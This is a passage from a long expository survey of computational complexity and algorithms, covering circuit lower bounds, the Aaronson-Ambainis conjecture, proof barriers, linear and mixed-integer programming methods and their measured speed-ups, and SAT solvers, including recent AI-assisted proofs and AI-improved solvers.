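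Lipton and Viglas published a simpler version of the argument in 1999. Suppose a program with very little memory could solve SAT in time n^c. The proof combines two moves:

- Any computation that takes T steps and little memory can be cut into √T blocks. Its result is correct if there are √T snapshots of the memory such that, for every block, running the program from one snapshot produces the next. Checking one block takes about √T steps. Adding a "there are" and a "for every" therefore halves the exponent of the running time.
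- A fast SAT program can replace a "there are" or a "for every" with ordinary computation, which multiplies the exponent by c. Removing both multiplies it by c².

If c² were less than 2, using both moves would speed up some computations beyond what the time hierarchy theorem allows. So c must be at least √2, or about 1.41. Williams found longer sequences of moves that raise this bound to 1.801, and in 2012 he and Sam Buss proved that no sequence of such moves can prove a higher one.

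### Counting queries

Theorists can also prove strong bounds by counting only how often an algorithm looks at its input, as in the proof that Grover's search is optimal. Aaronson points out in *Links, proofs, talks, jokes* that they can prove even exponential gaps between quantum and ordinary computers in this setting, but none outside it.

In November 2026 the company Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of a conjecture about these gaps, which Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had worked on since 2008. If a quantum algorithm makes T queries to its input bits, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in those bits. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that any such polynomial must have an influential bit if it varies enough from input to input. The influence of a bit is the average squared change in the polynomial when that bit flips.

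Turturean (2026) shows in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* that for degree d and variance V, some bit has influence at least a constant times V^(5/2)/d^6. Earlier bounds for general polynomials shrank exponentially as d grew. An ordinary computer can therefore imitate the quantum algorithm by querying the most influential bit, substituting its value into the polynomial, and repeating until the polynomial barely varies. It needs at most (4T)^8/(ε^14·δ^8) queries to estimate the probability of "yes" to within ε on all but a fraction δ of inputs.

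For a quantum algorithm with 10 queries and ε = δ = 0.1, this is about 6.6 × 10^34 queries, too many to run the simulation in practice. But the formula is polynomial in T, which rules out exponential quantum savings in queries for yes-or-no problems on typical inputs. Shor's factoring algorithm doesn't contradict this, because its quantum part finds the period of a repeating sequence, and only a tiny fraction of sequences repeat. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) add in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* that the claim is false for search problems, where Yamakawa and Zhandry have found an exponential gap.

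AI models produced the mathematics, in a system that Turturean built around an unreleased Anthropic model, so checking it was especially important. Aaronson's *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* records that two human mathematicians, Keller and Klein, retracted an earlier proof after Paata Ivanishvili found what looked like a fatal flaw in one lemma.

Lean has verified the new theorem. Blanc and colleagues, four researchers at MIT and Stanford whom neither company paid, worked through the proof and published a simpler version with weaker exponents. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026) gives another derivation. According to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Aaronson doesn't fully understand the proof but considers it correct. The Czech site Root.cz, in *Důkaz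 významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026), noted that the proof had not yet been through standard peer review.

A July 2026 preprint, *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization*, gives a query bound for a more practical task, finding the approximate minimum of a convex (bowl-shaped) function of d variables. The algorithm may choose points and learn the function's exact value at each, but not its slope. The preprint shows that this takes on the order of d²/log(d + 1) queries, or about 100,000 for 1,000 variables if the constant factor is 1. It also extends the bound to problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. The preprint appeared without peer review, and its result has had less public scrutiny than the Aaronson-Ambainis proof.

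Like the limit on Grover's search, both results apply only to the number of queries, not to general running time.

### Three barriers

Theorists have also proved that whole families of arguments can't settle P versus NP. They call these results barriers.

An oracle is an imaginary device that answers one kind of question in a single step. A proof relativizes if it still works when every program can consult the same oracle. In 1975, Baker, Gill and Solovay constructed one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them different, so no relativizing proof can settle whether P equals NP. The diagonal argument behind the time hierarchy theorem relativizes, because a program with an oracle can simulate other programs that use it. This barrier, called relativization, therefore rules out settling the question with simulation and diagonal arguments alone.

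The natural proofs barrier applies to circuit lower bounds. Many proofs of these bounds find a property that no function with small circuits has, then show that the hard function has it. Razborov and Rudich called such a proof natural if a large share of all functions have the property and a computer can test for it in time polynomial in the size of the function's table of values. In 1994 they showed that natural proofs can't give superpolynomial bounds for general circuits if strong pseudorandom functions exist. These are functions with small circuits that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones, and much of cryptography relies on them. Testing for a natural property would distinguish the two, since random functions often have it and pseudorandom ones never do.

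Algebrization extends the first barrier to arithmetization, a technique from around 1990. Arithmetization turns a logical formula into a polynomial by replacing "x and y" with xy and "not x" with 1 − x, then evaluates the polynomial at numbers other than 0 and 1. Some proofs that use it don't relativize. In 2008 Aaronson and Avi Wigderson defined a stronger kind of oracle access, which also lets programs evaluate a low-degree polynomial that agrees with the oracle on 0s and 1s. Known proofs by arithmetization still work in this setting, but P equals NP for some oracles and not for others. So arithmetization can't settle P versus NP, even combined with diagonal arguments. Chen, Hu and Ren (2025) note that some circuit lower bounds overcome the relativization barrier but are still subject to this one.

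A barrier rules out a method of proof, but other methods may still work. Williams found one by designing an algorithm that analyses ACC⁰ circuits faster than trying every input. These are constant-depth circuits that can include gates that count their true inputs modulo a fixed number. He proved that polynomial-size ACC⁰ circuits can't solve every problem in NEXP (the exponential-time counterpart of NP), because if they could, his algorithm would contradict a version of the time hierarchy theorem. Li and Yang call this approach promising, but say that no one has found suitable algorithms even for many other weak kinds of circuits.

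### Hard proofs or undiscovered algorithms

Superlinear lower bounds may be scarce either because the problems are hard and the proofs are difficult to find, or because fast algorithms exist and there are no such bounds to prove. The scarcity is poor evidence for either explanation. Gate elimination only proves bounds up to a small multiple of n, so the proven bounds would look much the same whether SAT needed 10n gates or 2^n.

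Problems whose hardness isn't in doubt give better evidence that the obstacle is finding proofs. NEXP contains problems that provably take exponential time on ordinary computers, but nobody has ruled out that shallow, polynomial-size circuits with majority gates could solve every problem in NEXP. A circuit family can use an unrelated design for every input length, which is an advantage over a program, but hardly anyone expects it to help that much. The natural proofs barrier is further evidence, because secure cryptography would block a large class of hardness proofs.

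*The Weak Rank Principle* (2026) gives a more direct result for one limited proof system, which reasons with polynomials over 0 and 1. For any function on n bits and large enough s, every proof in this system that the function has no circuit of s gates has a length exponential in some fixed power of s. Stronger proof systems might have shorter proofs.

Many individual problems may still have faster algorithms that no one has discovered. For instance, the bound on sorting data on disk rested on a conjecture that turned out to be false, and a faster algorithm followed. Andrey Kolmogorov reportedly suspected that every problem in P has circuits of linear size, and no one has refuted this. If he was right, no problem in P has a superlinear circuit lower bound, but SAT would still be hard, because linear-size circuits for all of P would imply that P and NP are different.

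## Linear programming

Linear programming means maximizing or minimizing a linear quantity, such as profit, subject to linear constraints. Airlines, refineries and delivery firms solve such problems every day. Nobody has proved a superlinear lower bound for it on a general-purpose computer, so our knowledge of its difficulty comes from the algorithms that solve it.

Suppose a workshop makes x tables and y chairs. A table takes three hours of carpentry and one of painting, and a chair takes one hour of each. The workshop has 120 hours of carpentry and 60 of painting, and it earns €50 per table and €30 per chair. The task is to maximise 50x + 30y subject to 3x + y ≤ 120 and x + y ≤ 60, with x and y at least 0.

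On a graph, the possible plans form a four-sided region with corners (0, 0), (40, 0), (30, 30) and (0, 60). Profit changes at a constant rate in any direction, so one of the corners must be optimal. Here it is (30, 30), which earns €2,400. Pricing carpentry at €10 an hour and painting at €20 proves this. At those prices, a table uses €50 worth of time and a chair uses €30 worth, which is what each earns. All the available time is worth €2,400, so no plan can earn more. Every linear program with an optimal solution has prices like these, and finding them is another linear program, called the dual.

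With two variables you can check every corner. With 100 variables that each range from 0 to 1, there are already 2^100 corners.

### The simplex method

George Dantzig invented the simplex method in 1947 while working on planning problems for the US Air Force. The method starts at one corner and repeatedly moves along an edge that improves the result. In the workshop, it might start at (0, 0) and add tables, which earn more than chairs, until carpentry runs out at (40, 0). From there, giving up one table frees enough carpentry for three chairs, a gain of €40, and this trade can be repeated until painting runs out at (30, 30). Moving along either edge from that corner lowers the profit, so the method stops. No other corner can be better, because the region has no dents.

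Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025) describes the simplex method as still among the most widely used for logistics, and cites the mathematician Sophie Huiberts as saying that nobody has seen it be slow in practice. But in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed a linear program on which it is very slow.

Klee and Minty's example is a slightly squashed cube. In two dimensions, x₁ lies between 0 and 1, x₂ lies between 0.1x₁ and 1 − 0.1x₁, and the goal is to maximise x₂. Since x₂ rises at every step of the path (0, 0), (1, 0.1), (1, 0.9), (0, 1), the simplex method may visit all four corners, although an edge leads directly from the first to the last. In three dimensions, a third variable, x₃, lies between 0.1x₂ and 1 − 0.1x₂, and the goal is to maximise x₃ instead. The path can go through the four bottom corners, cross to the top, and go through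 the four top corners in reverse. Each extra variable doubles the number of corners on the path. Klee and Minty scaled the variables so that Dantzig's rule for choosing an edge follows this path. With 50 variables, that takes 2^50 − 1 moves, or about 36 years at a million moves a second.

Other rules avoid being slow on this example, but researchers have built similar bad examples for almost all of them. The best proven upper bound, for a rule that makes random choices, grows roughly like 2^√d for d variables, which is subexponential but not polynomial.

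No rule can take fewer moves than the shortest path along the edges. In 1957 Warren Hirsch suggested that at most n − d edges separate any two corners of a region with d variables and n constraints. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded Hirsch's limit by only 5%, and the distance could still have been polynomial in n and d. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published a proof that no polynomial bound holds. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that this rules out a polynomial-time simplex method that visits only exact corners. She hadn't read the proof, but believed it because it came with a Lean certificate. The smallest region the proof constructs has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, so the result doesn't affect practical use of the simplex method.

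### Why simplex is usually fast

Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, gave an influential explanation for the method's speed in practice. They took the worst possible input, added a little random noise to its numbers, and averaged the running time over the noise. They proved that this average is polynomial in the input size and 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Inputs like the Klee-Minty cube depend on finely balanced numbers, which the noise disrupts.

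Their polynomial was enormous. Huiberts, Lee and Zhang (2022), in *Upper and Lower Bounds on the Smoothed Complexity of the Simplex Method*, and Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, have since proved much smaller bounds. The last column of the table applies them to 100 variables, 1,000 constraints and σ = 0.01, ignoring constant factors:

| Source | Bound | Example |
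|---|---|---|
| Spielman and Teng | σ^(−30) · d^55 · n^86 steps | 10^428 |
| Huiberts and colleagues | σ^(−3/2) · d^(13/4) · (log n)^(7/4) moves | 93 billion |
| Bach and Huiberts | σ^(−1/2) · d^(11/4) · (log n)^(7/4) moves | 93 million |

In practice, a simplex run of this size would probably take a few thousand moves, so the theory still overestimates by a lot. The noise term can't be improved much, since Bach and Huiberts show that no simplex method can do better than σ^(−1/2), apart from logarithmic factors.

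Smoothed analysis also doesn't describe real inputs very well. Most coefficients in an industrial linear program are exactly zero, and the noise it adds would make them all nonzero. However, real solvers deliberately shift the constraint limits slightly, and Huiberts and her co-authors have proved that some simplex methods with such shifts run in polynomial time. If OpenAI's disproof is right, the shifts provably speed up the method, because without them no polynomial bound is possible.

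### Polynomial-time methods

Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that the ellipsoid method solves linear programs in polynomial time. The method looks for any point that satisfies all the constraints, and you can turn an optimisation problem into this form by requiring a solution and a set of prices with equal totals. It works as follows:

1. Start with a ball so large that it must contain a solution if there is one.
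2. Test the centre. If it satisfies every constraint, stop.
3. Otherwise, a violated constraint shows which half of the ball to discard. Draw the smallest ellipsoid around the other half and test its centre.
4. Repeat until the ellipsoid is too small to contain a region of solutions.

With 100 variables, each round reduces the volume by at least about 0.5%, so halving it may take 140 rounds. The number of rounds is at most on the order of d²L, where d is the number of variables and L is the number of bits needed to write the input. A small adjustment to the constraints handles solution sets that have no volume.

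The ellipsoid method was a theoretical success, but according to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), no implementation has performed satisfactorily, despite serious attempts. The book also reports that researchers kept one of the method's ideas, that an algorithm can work with more constraints than anyone could list if it can find a violated one. They combined this idea with a simplex method and gave up the polynomial guarantee. Their programs can prove that a solution with 10^10 variables is optimal and satisfies more than 2^100,000 constraints.

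In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published an interior-point method that ran in polynomial time and was practical. Most modern versions add a penalty that grows without limit as a plan approaches the edge of the region. With a heavy penalty, the best plan is near the middle. As the penalty shrinks, the best plan moves along a curve, called the central path, to an optimal solution. The algorithm reduces the penalty a little, corrects its position by solving a system of linear equations, and repeats.

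The best proven bound for these methods is on the order of √n·L steps. *ArcLP* (2026) presents a software implementation of one algorithm with this bound. For a million constraints, √n alone is 1,000, but in practice a few dozen steps are usually enough.

### Running times and matrix multiplication

Suppose a linear program has about n variables and n constraints, and most coefficients are nonzero. Each interior-point step solves a system of n equations, which takes about as long as multiplying two n-by-n matrices. That time is about n^ω, where ω is the matrix multiplication exponent, so √n steps take about n^(ω + 0.5).

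In 2019 Cohen, Lee and Song removed almost all of the extra √n. The equations change only slightly between steps, so their algorithm keeps an approximate solution to the last system and updates only the parts that have changed noticeably. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total time is proportional to n^ω + n^(2.5 − α/2) + n^(2 + 1/6), where α, which is at least 0.32, describes how thin a rectangular matrix must be for multiplication to take only about n² steps. With ω = 2.371, the exponent that held until October 2026, the first term is the largest, so solving a linear program takes about as long as multiplying two matrices.

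With OpenAI's newer exponent of 2.25, the second term would be the largest, so the bound for linear programming would fall only to about n^2.34 unless α also improves. Reading the coefficients takes n² steps, and no one has proved that solving the program takes longer. For n = 10,000, the gap between n^2.34 and n² allows a speed-up of at most about 23-fold, ignoring constants and logarithms. The November lower bound for matrix multiplication doesn't narrow this gap, because no one has proved that solving one linear program requires multiplying matrices.

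Programs with many more constraints than variables leave even less room for improvement. In 2021 van den Brand and six co-authors published an algorithm that takes about nd + d^2.5 steps for n constraints and d variables. With 1,000 variables, the first term dominates once there are more than about 32,000 constraints. In that case the algorithm is optimal up to logarithmic factors, at least for dense inputs and moderately long numbers, because nd is the number of coefficients in the input. These results are all theoretical, and commercial solvers use other algorithms that exploit zeros in the input.

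### Strongly polynomial algorithms

A weakness of the polynomial bounds above is that they depend on the length of the numbers in the constraints. With longer numbers, both the ellipsoid method and interior-point methods may need more steps, as well as more time for each step. These methods approach a solution gradually, and when the numbers are long, two corners can be so close together that the methods need many steps to tell them apart.

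An algorithm is strongly polynomial if its number of arithmetic steps is at most polynomial in how many numbers the input contains, however long those numbers are, and its intermediate results don't become too long. Elimination is a strongly polynomial algorithm for solving linear equations. Whether linear programming has one is the ninth problem on Stephen Smale's 1998 list of problems for the next century.

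The difference matters little in practice, because most data fit into 64 bits, but it matters more for problems that reduce to linear programs with enormous numbers. *Linear Programming Problem Solved By a Special Substitution Method* (2026) cites Sven Schewe's proof that parity games and mean-payoff games, two kinds of game on networks, reduce to linear programming. The reduction can produce numbers with exponentially many digits, so a method whose step count grows with the length of the numbers does not give a fast algorithm for these games.

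Researchers had solved several special cases:

- In the 1980s Éva Tardos found strongly polynomial algorithms for minimum-cost flow, and then for all linear programs whose constraint coefficients are small whole numbers. The limits and profits can be any size.
- *Revisiting Tardos's Framework for Linear Programming* (2020) extends her approach to general coefficients. The running time depends on a measure of how badly behaved the coefficients are, but not on the limits or profits.
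- Koh, Natura and colleagues solved linear programs with at most two nonzero coefficients in each constraint, or at most two for each variable.
- *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (2026), from October, covers some programs whose central path is easy to approximate with straight lines.

In 2018 Allamigeon, Benchimol, Gaubert and Joswig constructed linear programs on which standard interior-point methods need exponentially many steps. The coefficients differ so much in scale that the central path has exponentially many bends, and any method that stays close to the path in straight steps must follow them all. In 2022 Allamigeon, Gaubert and Vandame extended this result to the whole usual family of penalties. The examples need extremely long numbers, so they don't contradict the √n·L bound.

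Another approach takes shortcuts through the interior in directions that would be edges if the limits were different. In February 2026, Natura proved in *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* that a short route of this kind always exists. An algorithm that finds such routes would solve Smale's problem, but the proof doesn't provide one.

### Claimed solutions

People have announced solutions to Smale's problem before. *Dig up a forgotten treasure* (Chan-Hon-Tong, 2019) argued that a 2015 algorithm by Sergei Chubanov had already solved it. But the number of steps in Chubanov's general algorithm depends on the length of the numbers, and specialists continued to treat the problem as open. The April 2026 preprint that cites Schewe also claims a strongly polynomial method, based on substituting variables, and doesn't seem to have persuaded anyone either. Natura's paper and that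 preprint, which appeared within three months of each other, both describe the problem as unsolved before their own work.

OpenAI's claim of 24 November 2026 is much more credible. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) describes a 58-page companion paper with a deterministic, strongly polynomial algorithm for all linear programs. An unnamed internal model produced the paper, and OpenAI says that Lean has checked its key claims. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) treats the result as a discovery and reports that Jesús De Loera, another specialist, is planning an online seminar about it. The same release contains a polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic games with perfect information. In October, *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) had listed only a slower, quasipolynomial one.

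By 30 November no human had publicly verified the linear programming proof. OpenAI's earlier papers give some reason for caution. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of more than 700 manuscripts within two days, and that only about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs.

A Lean proof makes an ordinary mathematical error unlikely, but the formal statement may differ from the one in the paper. According to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Anders Hansen's team found such a mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes equations, though Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem. A statement about running time is especially easy to get subtly wrong because it must define the permitted operations and limit the length of intermediate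 numbers. The claim is probably correct, but specialists still need to check exactly what Lean has verified.

Even if it is, it may not give anyone a faster solver. Faisal gives no running time, and "strongly polynomial" would include n^50.

### Measured gains in linear programming

The best-known figure for practical progress comes from Martin Grötschel. A 2010 report to the US president quoted his example of a production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about one minute in 2003. That is a speedup by a factor of 43 million, the product of a factor of about 1,000 from faster computers and about 43,000 from better algorithms.

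This was a single, unusually favourable model. Robert Bixby, who co-founded the companies behind the solvers CPLEX and Gurobi, compared old and new software on a large collection of models. He found an average speedup between 1988 and 2004 of about 3,300 times from algorithms and 1,600 times from hardware. The 1988 software had only a basic simplex method, while in 2004 he could choose the fastest of two simplex methods and an interior-point method for each model. Better handling of zeros and automatic simplification of the input also helped.

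Progress then slowed. Koch and co-authors (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, ran solvers from both ends of that period and found that linear programming algorithms had become about nine times faster and hardware about 20 times faster.

Since then, much of the new work has used graphics processors (GPUs). Simplex and interior-point methods spend much of their time solving linear equations, which is hard to divide among thousands of small processors. In 2021 David Applegate and colleagues published PDLP, a first-order method that avoids this. It starts with a rough plan and a rough price for each resource. If the plan uses too much of a resource, that resource's price rises. If an activity earns more than its resources cost at current prices, the plan includes more of it. Each round only multiplies the table of coefficients by a list of numbers, which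 GPUs do very quickly.

A first-order method may need many thousands of rounds and is slow to reach high accuracy. Lu and Yang reported in 2023 that a GPU version was roughly comparable to Gurobi on benchmark problems at moderate accuracy. Speed-ups over older solvers in such tests come from both a new algorithm and different hardware, so they can't be added to Bixby's or Koch's algorithmic factors.

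### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. That requirement makes the problem NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. If the workshop has 121 hours of carpentry instead of 120, the best plan is 30.5 tables and 29.5 chairs, for €2,410, but the workshop can't sell half a table.

Solvers deal with this using a method called branch and bound. They split the problem into one version with at most 30 tables and another with at least 31. The best plan in the first is 30 tables and 30 chairs, which earns €2,400. The best in the second is 31 tables and 28 chairs, which earns €2,390. Both consist of whole numbers, so the first is optimal. In larger problems the splitting continues, possibly into billions of cases, but a solver can discard any case whose linear program has a worse optimum than the best whole-number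 plan found so far. Solvers also add cutting planes, extra constraints that exclude fractional solutions but no whole-number ones.

Improvements in these techniques multiply, because a better bound near the start can remove millions of later cases. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites an estimate by Bixby that solvers became 780,000 times faster between 1991 and 2015 on the same hardware. Koch and co-authors found a factor of only about 50 for 2001 to 2020. The estimates compare as follows:

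| Estimate | Problem | Period | Gain from algorithms | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grötschel | One linear program | 1988–2003 | 43,000 | 104% |
| Bixby | Linear programs | 1988–2004 | 3,300 | 66% |
| Koch and co-authors | Linear programs | 2001–2020 | 9 | 12% |
| Bixby | Mixed-integer programs | 1991–2015 | 780,000 | 76% |
| Koch and co-authors | Mixed-integer programs | 2001–2020 | 50 | 23% |

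The results differ partly because Bixby's periods include the 1990s, when solvers first adopted many techniques that theorists had known for decades. Bixby also compared each release with the one before and multiplied the gains, while Koch and co-authors compared old and new solvers directly. Their averages leave out problems that the new solvers finish in seconds and the old ones could not finish at all, so they say that their factors considerably underestimate algorithmic progress.

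Bixby also had a commercial interest in large numbers. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) points this out, but adds that his time limit on each run made the older solvers look better than they were. (It describes his 21-year comparison as linear programming, although he was apparently timing mixed-integer problems, which is an easy way to confuse the two sets of figures.)

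Gains from hardware and algorithms can't be completely separated either. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) notes that more computing power made it possible to use more advanced algorithms. For mixed-integer solvers, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) gives a combined gain of three to six orders of magnitude since the early 2000s. Koch's total of about 1,000-fold is at the bottom of that range.

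AI agents may now offer another gain by designing an algorithm for each problem. In *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, Rybin (2026) gave a single agent ten mixed-integer problems from a public library that commercial solvers had failed to settle in nine years. He asked it to design an algorithm for each one, and claims that it outperformed all human-designed software at finding and proving optimal solutions, usually in about half an hour. However, Rybin chose the problems himself, the agent could search the internet, and other researchers had already published a few of the solutions. His note has not been peer-reviewed. If the result holds up, it shows that general solvers leave a lot of room for improvement on individual problems, but it doesn't provide a faster general algorithm.

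## SAT solving in practice

SAT solvers are programs that find values that make a logical formula true or prove that no such values exist. Chip designers use them to check that a redesigned circuit still behaves like the original. They write a formula that can be satisfied exactly when some input makes the two circuits give different outputs. If the solver proves the formula unsatisfiable, the circuits are equivalent.

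Such formulas can be very large. In *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models*, Sun, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested solvers on one family of formulas averaging 11.7 million variables and 54 million clauses. Trying every assignment for a formula that size would take 2^11,700,000 steps, but solvers routinely handle many formulas with millions of variables.

### Backtracking search

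A solver usually receives its formula as a list of clauses. Each clause is a list of literals (variables or their negations), at least one of which must be true. Davis, Logemann and Loveland published the DPLL algorithm in 1962, building on work by Davis and Putnam. The algorithm guesses a value for one variable and then applies unit propagation, which looks for clauses in which every literal but one is false. The remaining literal in such a clause must be true, and making it true may force the values of other variables. If propagation makes a clause false, the algorithm returns to its latest guess and tries the other value.

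Take a formula with six variables and five clauses:

1. not a, or not d, or e
2. not a, or not d, or not e
3. not a, or d, or f
4. not a, or d, or not f
5. a, or b, or c

Suppose the solver guesses the variables in alphabetical order and tries "true" first. Setting a, b and c to true forces nothing. When d is also true, clause 1 forces e to be true, which makes clause 2 false. When d is false, clause 3 forces f to be true, which makes clause 4 false. Both values of d have failed, so the solver goes back to c, makes it false, and reaches the same two dead ends. It then repeats all of this with b false. The solver tries making a false only after eight dead ends, and this satisfies the first four clauses at once. Setting b to true satisfies the fifth.

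### Clause learning

The values of b and c did not contribute to those failures. Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) traces each dead end to its cause and adds a clause to the formula that rules it out. At the first dead end, a and d are both true, so clauses 1 and 2 require opposite values of e. The solver therefore adds the clause "not a, or not d".

It then undoes its guesses for b and c as well as d, because the new clause forces d to be false as soon as a is true. Clauses 3 and 4 now conflict over f, and combining them gives "not a, or d". Together with the first learned clause, this gives "not a". The solver has reached two dead ends instead of eight to find that a must be false. With 20 irrelevant variables in place of b and c, DPLL would reach about two million dead ends if it guessed in this order, and CDCL would still reach two.

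CDCL solvers also rely on several other techniques:

- They keep track of only two literals in each clause and look at the clause again only when one of those becomes false. A clause with two literals that could still be true can't force anything, so most guesses leave most clauses untouched.
- They prefer to guess variables that took part in recent conflicts.
- They often restart the search from the beginning but keep the most useful learned clauses.
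- They simplify the formula before the search and during it.

Donald Knuth wrote a DPLL solver and a CDCL solver in the same style and without hardware tricks, which makes the effect of clause learning easier to isolate. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) ran both on a 2019 computer, with 15 minutes for each of 200 formulas. The DPLL solver solved 4 and the CDCL solver 98. When a separate program simplified the formulas first, they solved 45 and 104.

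### Old solvers against old computers

In their main experiment, Fichte and colleagues compared two decades of progress in algorithms with two decades of progress in hardware. They ran solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a 2019 computer at up to 3 GHz, and solvers from 2016 and 2019 on a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 MB of memory per formula.

The 200 formulas came from an existing collection of industrial, random and hand-made problems from competitions held up to 2013. Fichte and colleagues rejected one older collection because a modern solver finished almost all of it in under a second each, and they avoided the largest recent formulas because the old computer couldn't run them. The numbers of formulas solved were:

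| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers on the old computer solved an average of 94 formulas, and the old solvers on the new computer solved an average of 80. The teams tied at 124 when counting every formula that at least one of a team's solvers solved. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware, a conclusion slightly more favourable to algorithms than that of Katja Grace's 2013 survey of several fields.

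Progress in hardware and progress in algorithms also reinforced each other. Old solvers on the old computer solved an average of 53 formulas. New hardware alone added 27 and new algorithms alone added 41, but together they added 138. This may be partly because developers design modern solvers for modern machines. MapleSat, for example, was the best solver on the new computer but only the third best on the old one.

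The choice of formulas could bias the result in either direction. Many developers had used this collection to tune their solvers, which helps the newer ones. Leaving out very large formulas probably helps the older ones.

The experiment also gives little evidence about whether progress has continued. MiniSat, from 2008, solved 178 formulas on the new computer, so most of the gain since siege came within five years. But the set had only 200 formulas, which left later solvers little room to do better. In a talk, Biere (2024), who leads the development of the solvers Kissat and CaDiCaL, disputed a claim that SAT solving had seen no major performance breakthrough in nearly two decades. Those making the claim included João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah, who wrote Grasp, the oldest solver in the table. Biere reran 25 past competition winners on identical hardware, using formulas from seven years,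 to show that solvers were still getting faster.

### Recent competitions

The annual SAT Competition gives solvers a fixed time for each formula. In the main track, a claim that a formula is unsatisfiable counts only if the solver also produces a proof that a separate program can check. The overall winners of the last two years were:

| Year | Track | Winner | Formulas solved | Time limit per formula |
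|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Main | AE-Kissat-MAB | 327 of 400 | 5,000 seconds |
| 2025 | Parallel | MallobSat | 337 of 400 | 1,000 seconds |
| 2026 | Main | satsuma-iter+kissat | 276 | 5,000 seconds |
| 2026 | Parallel, 32 cores | mallob-quick | 300 | 1,000 seconds |
| 2026 | Cloud, 800 cores | mallob-quick | 301 | 200 seconds |

The 2025 figures come from *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025), and the 2026 figures from *Our FLoC 2026* (SAtRes, 2026), a report by the research group behind mallob-quick. The formulas change every year, so the lower count in 2026 doesn't mean that solvers got worse. The SAT Competition (2026) required each main-track team to submit 20 new formulas, at least half of them neither too easy nor too hard for current solvers.

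The cloud version of mallob-quick solved only one more formula than the 32-core version, despite having five times as much total processor time per formula. However, its time limit was a fifth as long.

### Solvers that AI has improved

*The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) reports that the developers of the 2025 winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, used large language models to improve the code of an existing solver. AE-Kissat-MAB solved 327 formulas, and the runner-up, Kissat-public, solved 321. The winner solved more satisfiable formulas (173 to 163) but fewer unsatisfiable ones (154 to 158).

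*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from NVIDIA, describes AI agents that rewrite whole solvers. The agents started with five solvers from 2024 and spent 70 rounds changing them and testing the changes on the 2024 competition formulas. The best resulting solver solved 347 of the 2025 formulas, compared with 334 for the 2025 winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, on the same machines. Yu and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, and they call AE-Kissat-MAB "human-designed" even though its developers used language models.

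Larger gains have come from specializing solvers to one family of formulas. Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite up to seven functions of a simple CDCL solver for each of 11 families. The resulting solvers scored about 30% better on average than Kissat and CaDiCaL, but did poorly on other families. On one family, ordinary tuning of Kissat's settings worked far better, mostly because it switched off two simplification steps.

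Green and colleagues went further and had an agent write a solver from scratch for each of 189 families, at an average cost of $37. They tested each solver on formulas that the agent hadn't seen and compared it with whichever of four past competition winners was fastest on that family. The new solvers were five times as fast on average, including the time to check their answers, and at least 100 times as fast on 14% of families. They matched or beat the past winners on 64% of families, but a general solver was still the better choice on the rest.

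Many of these specialised solvers don't use CDCL. One detects formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proves them unsatisfiable by showing that there are more rooks than rows. This approach is safe because the proofs can be checked without trusting the code that an agent wrote.

Green and colleagues also say that a solver combining over a hundred specialists won "the SAT track" in 2026. They probably mean one of the SAT Competition's new categories for AI-generated solvers. According to the competition's *Competition Tracks*, such solvers weren't eligible for the regular prizes, and satsuma-iter+kissat won the main track.

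Neural networks that guide the search itself have been less successful so far. In *Learning How to Cube* (2026), a trained model with four billion parameters only matched the best hand-written rule for splitting hard formulas into easier ones.

### Structure and worst cases

None of this contradicts the belief that SAT is hard in the worst case. If P and NP are different, every polynomial-time algorithm fails on some formulas, but those needn't be formulas that engineers want to solve.

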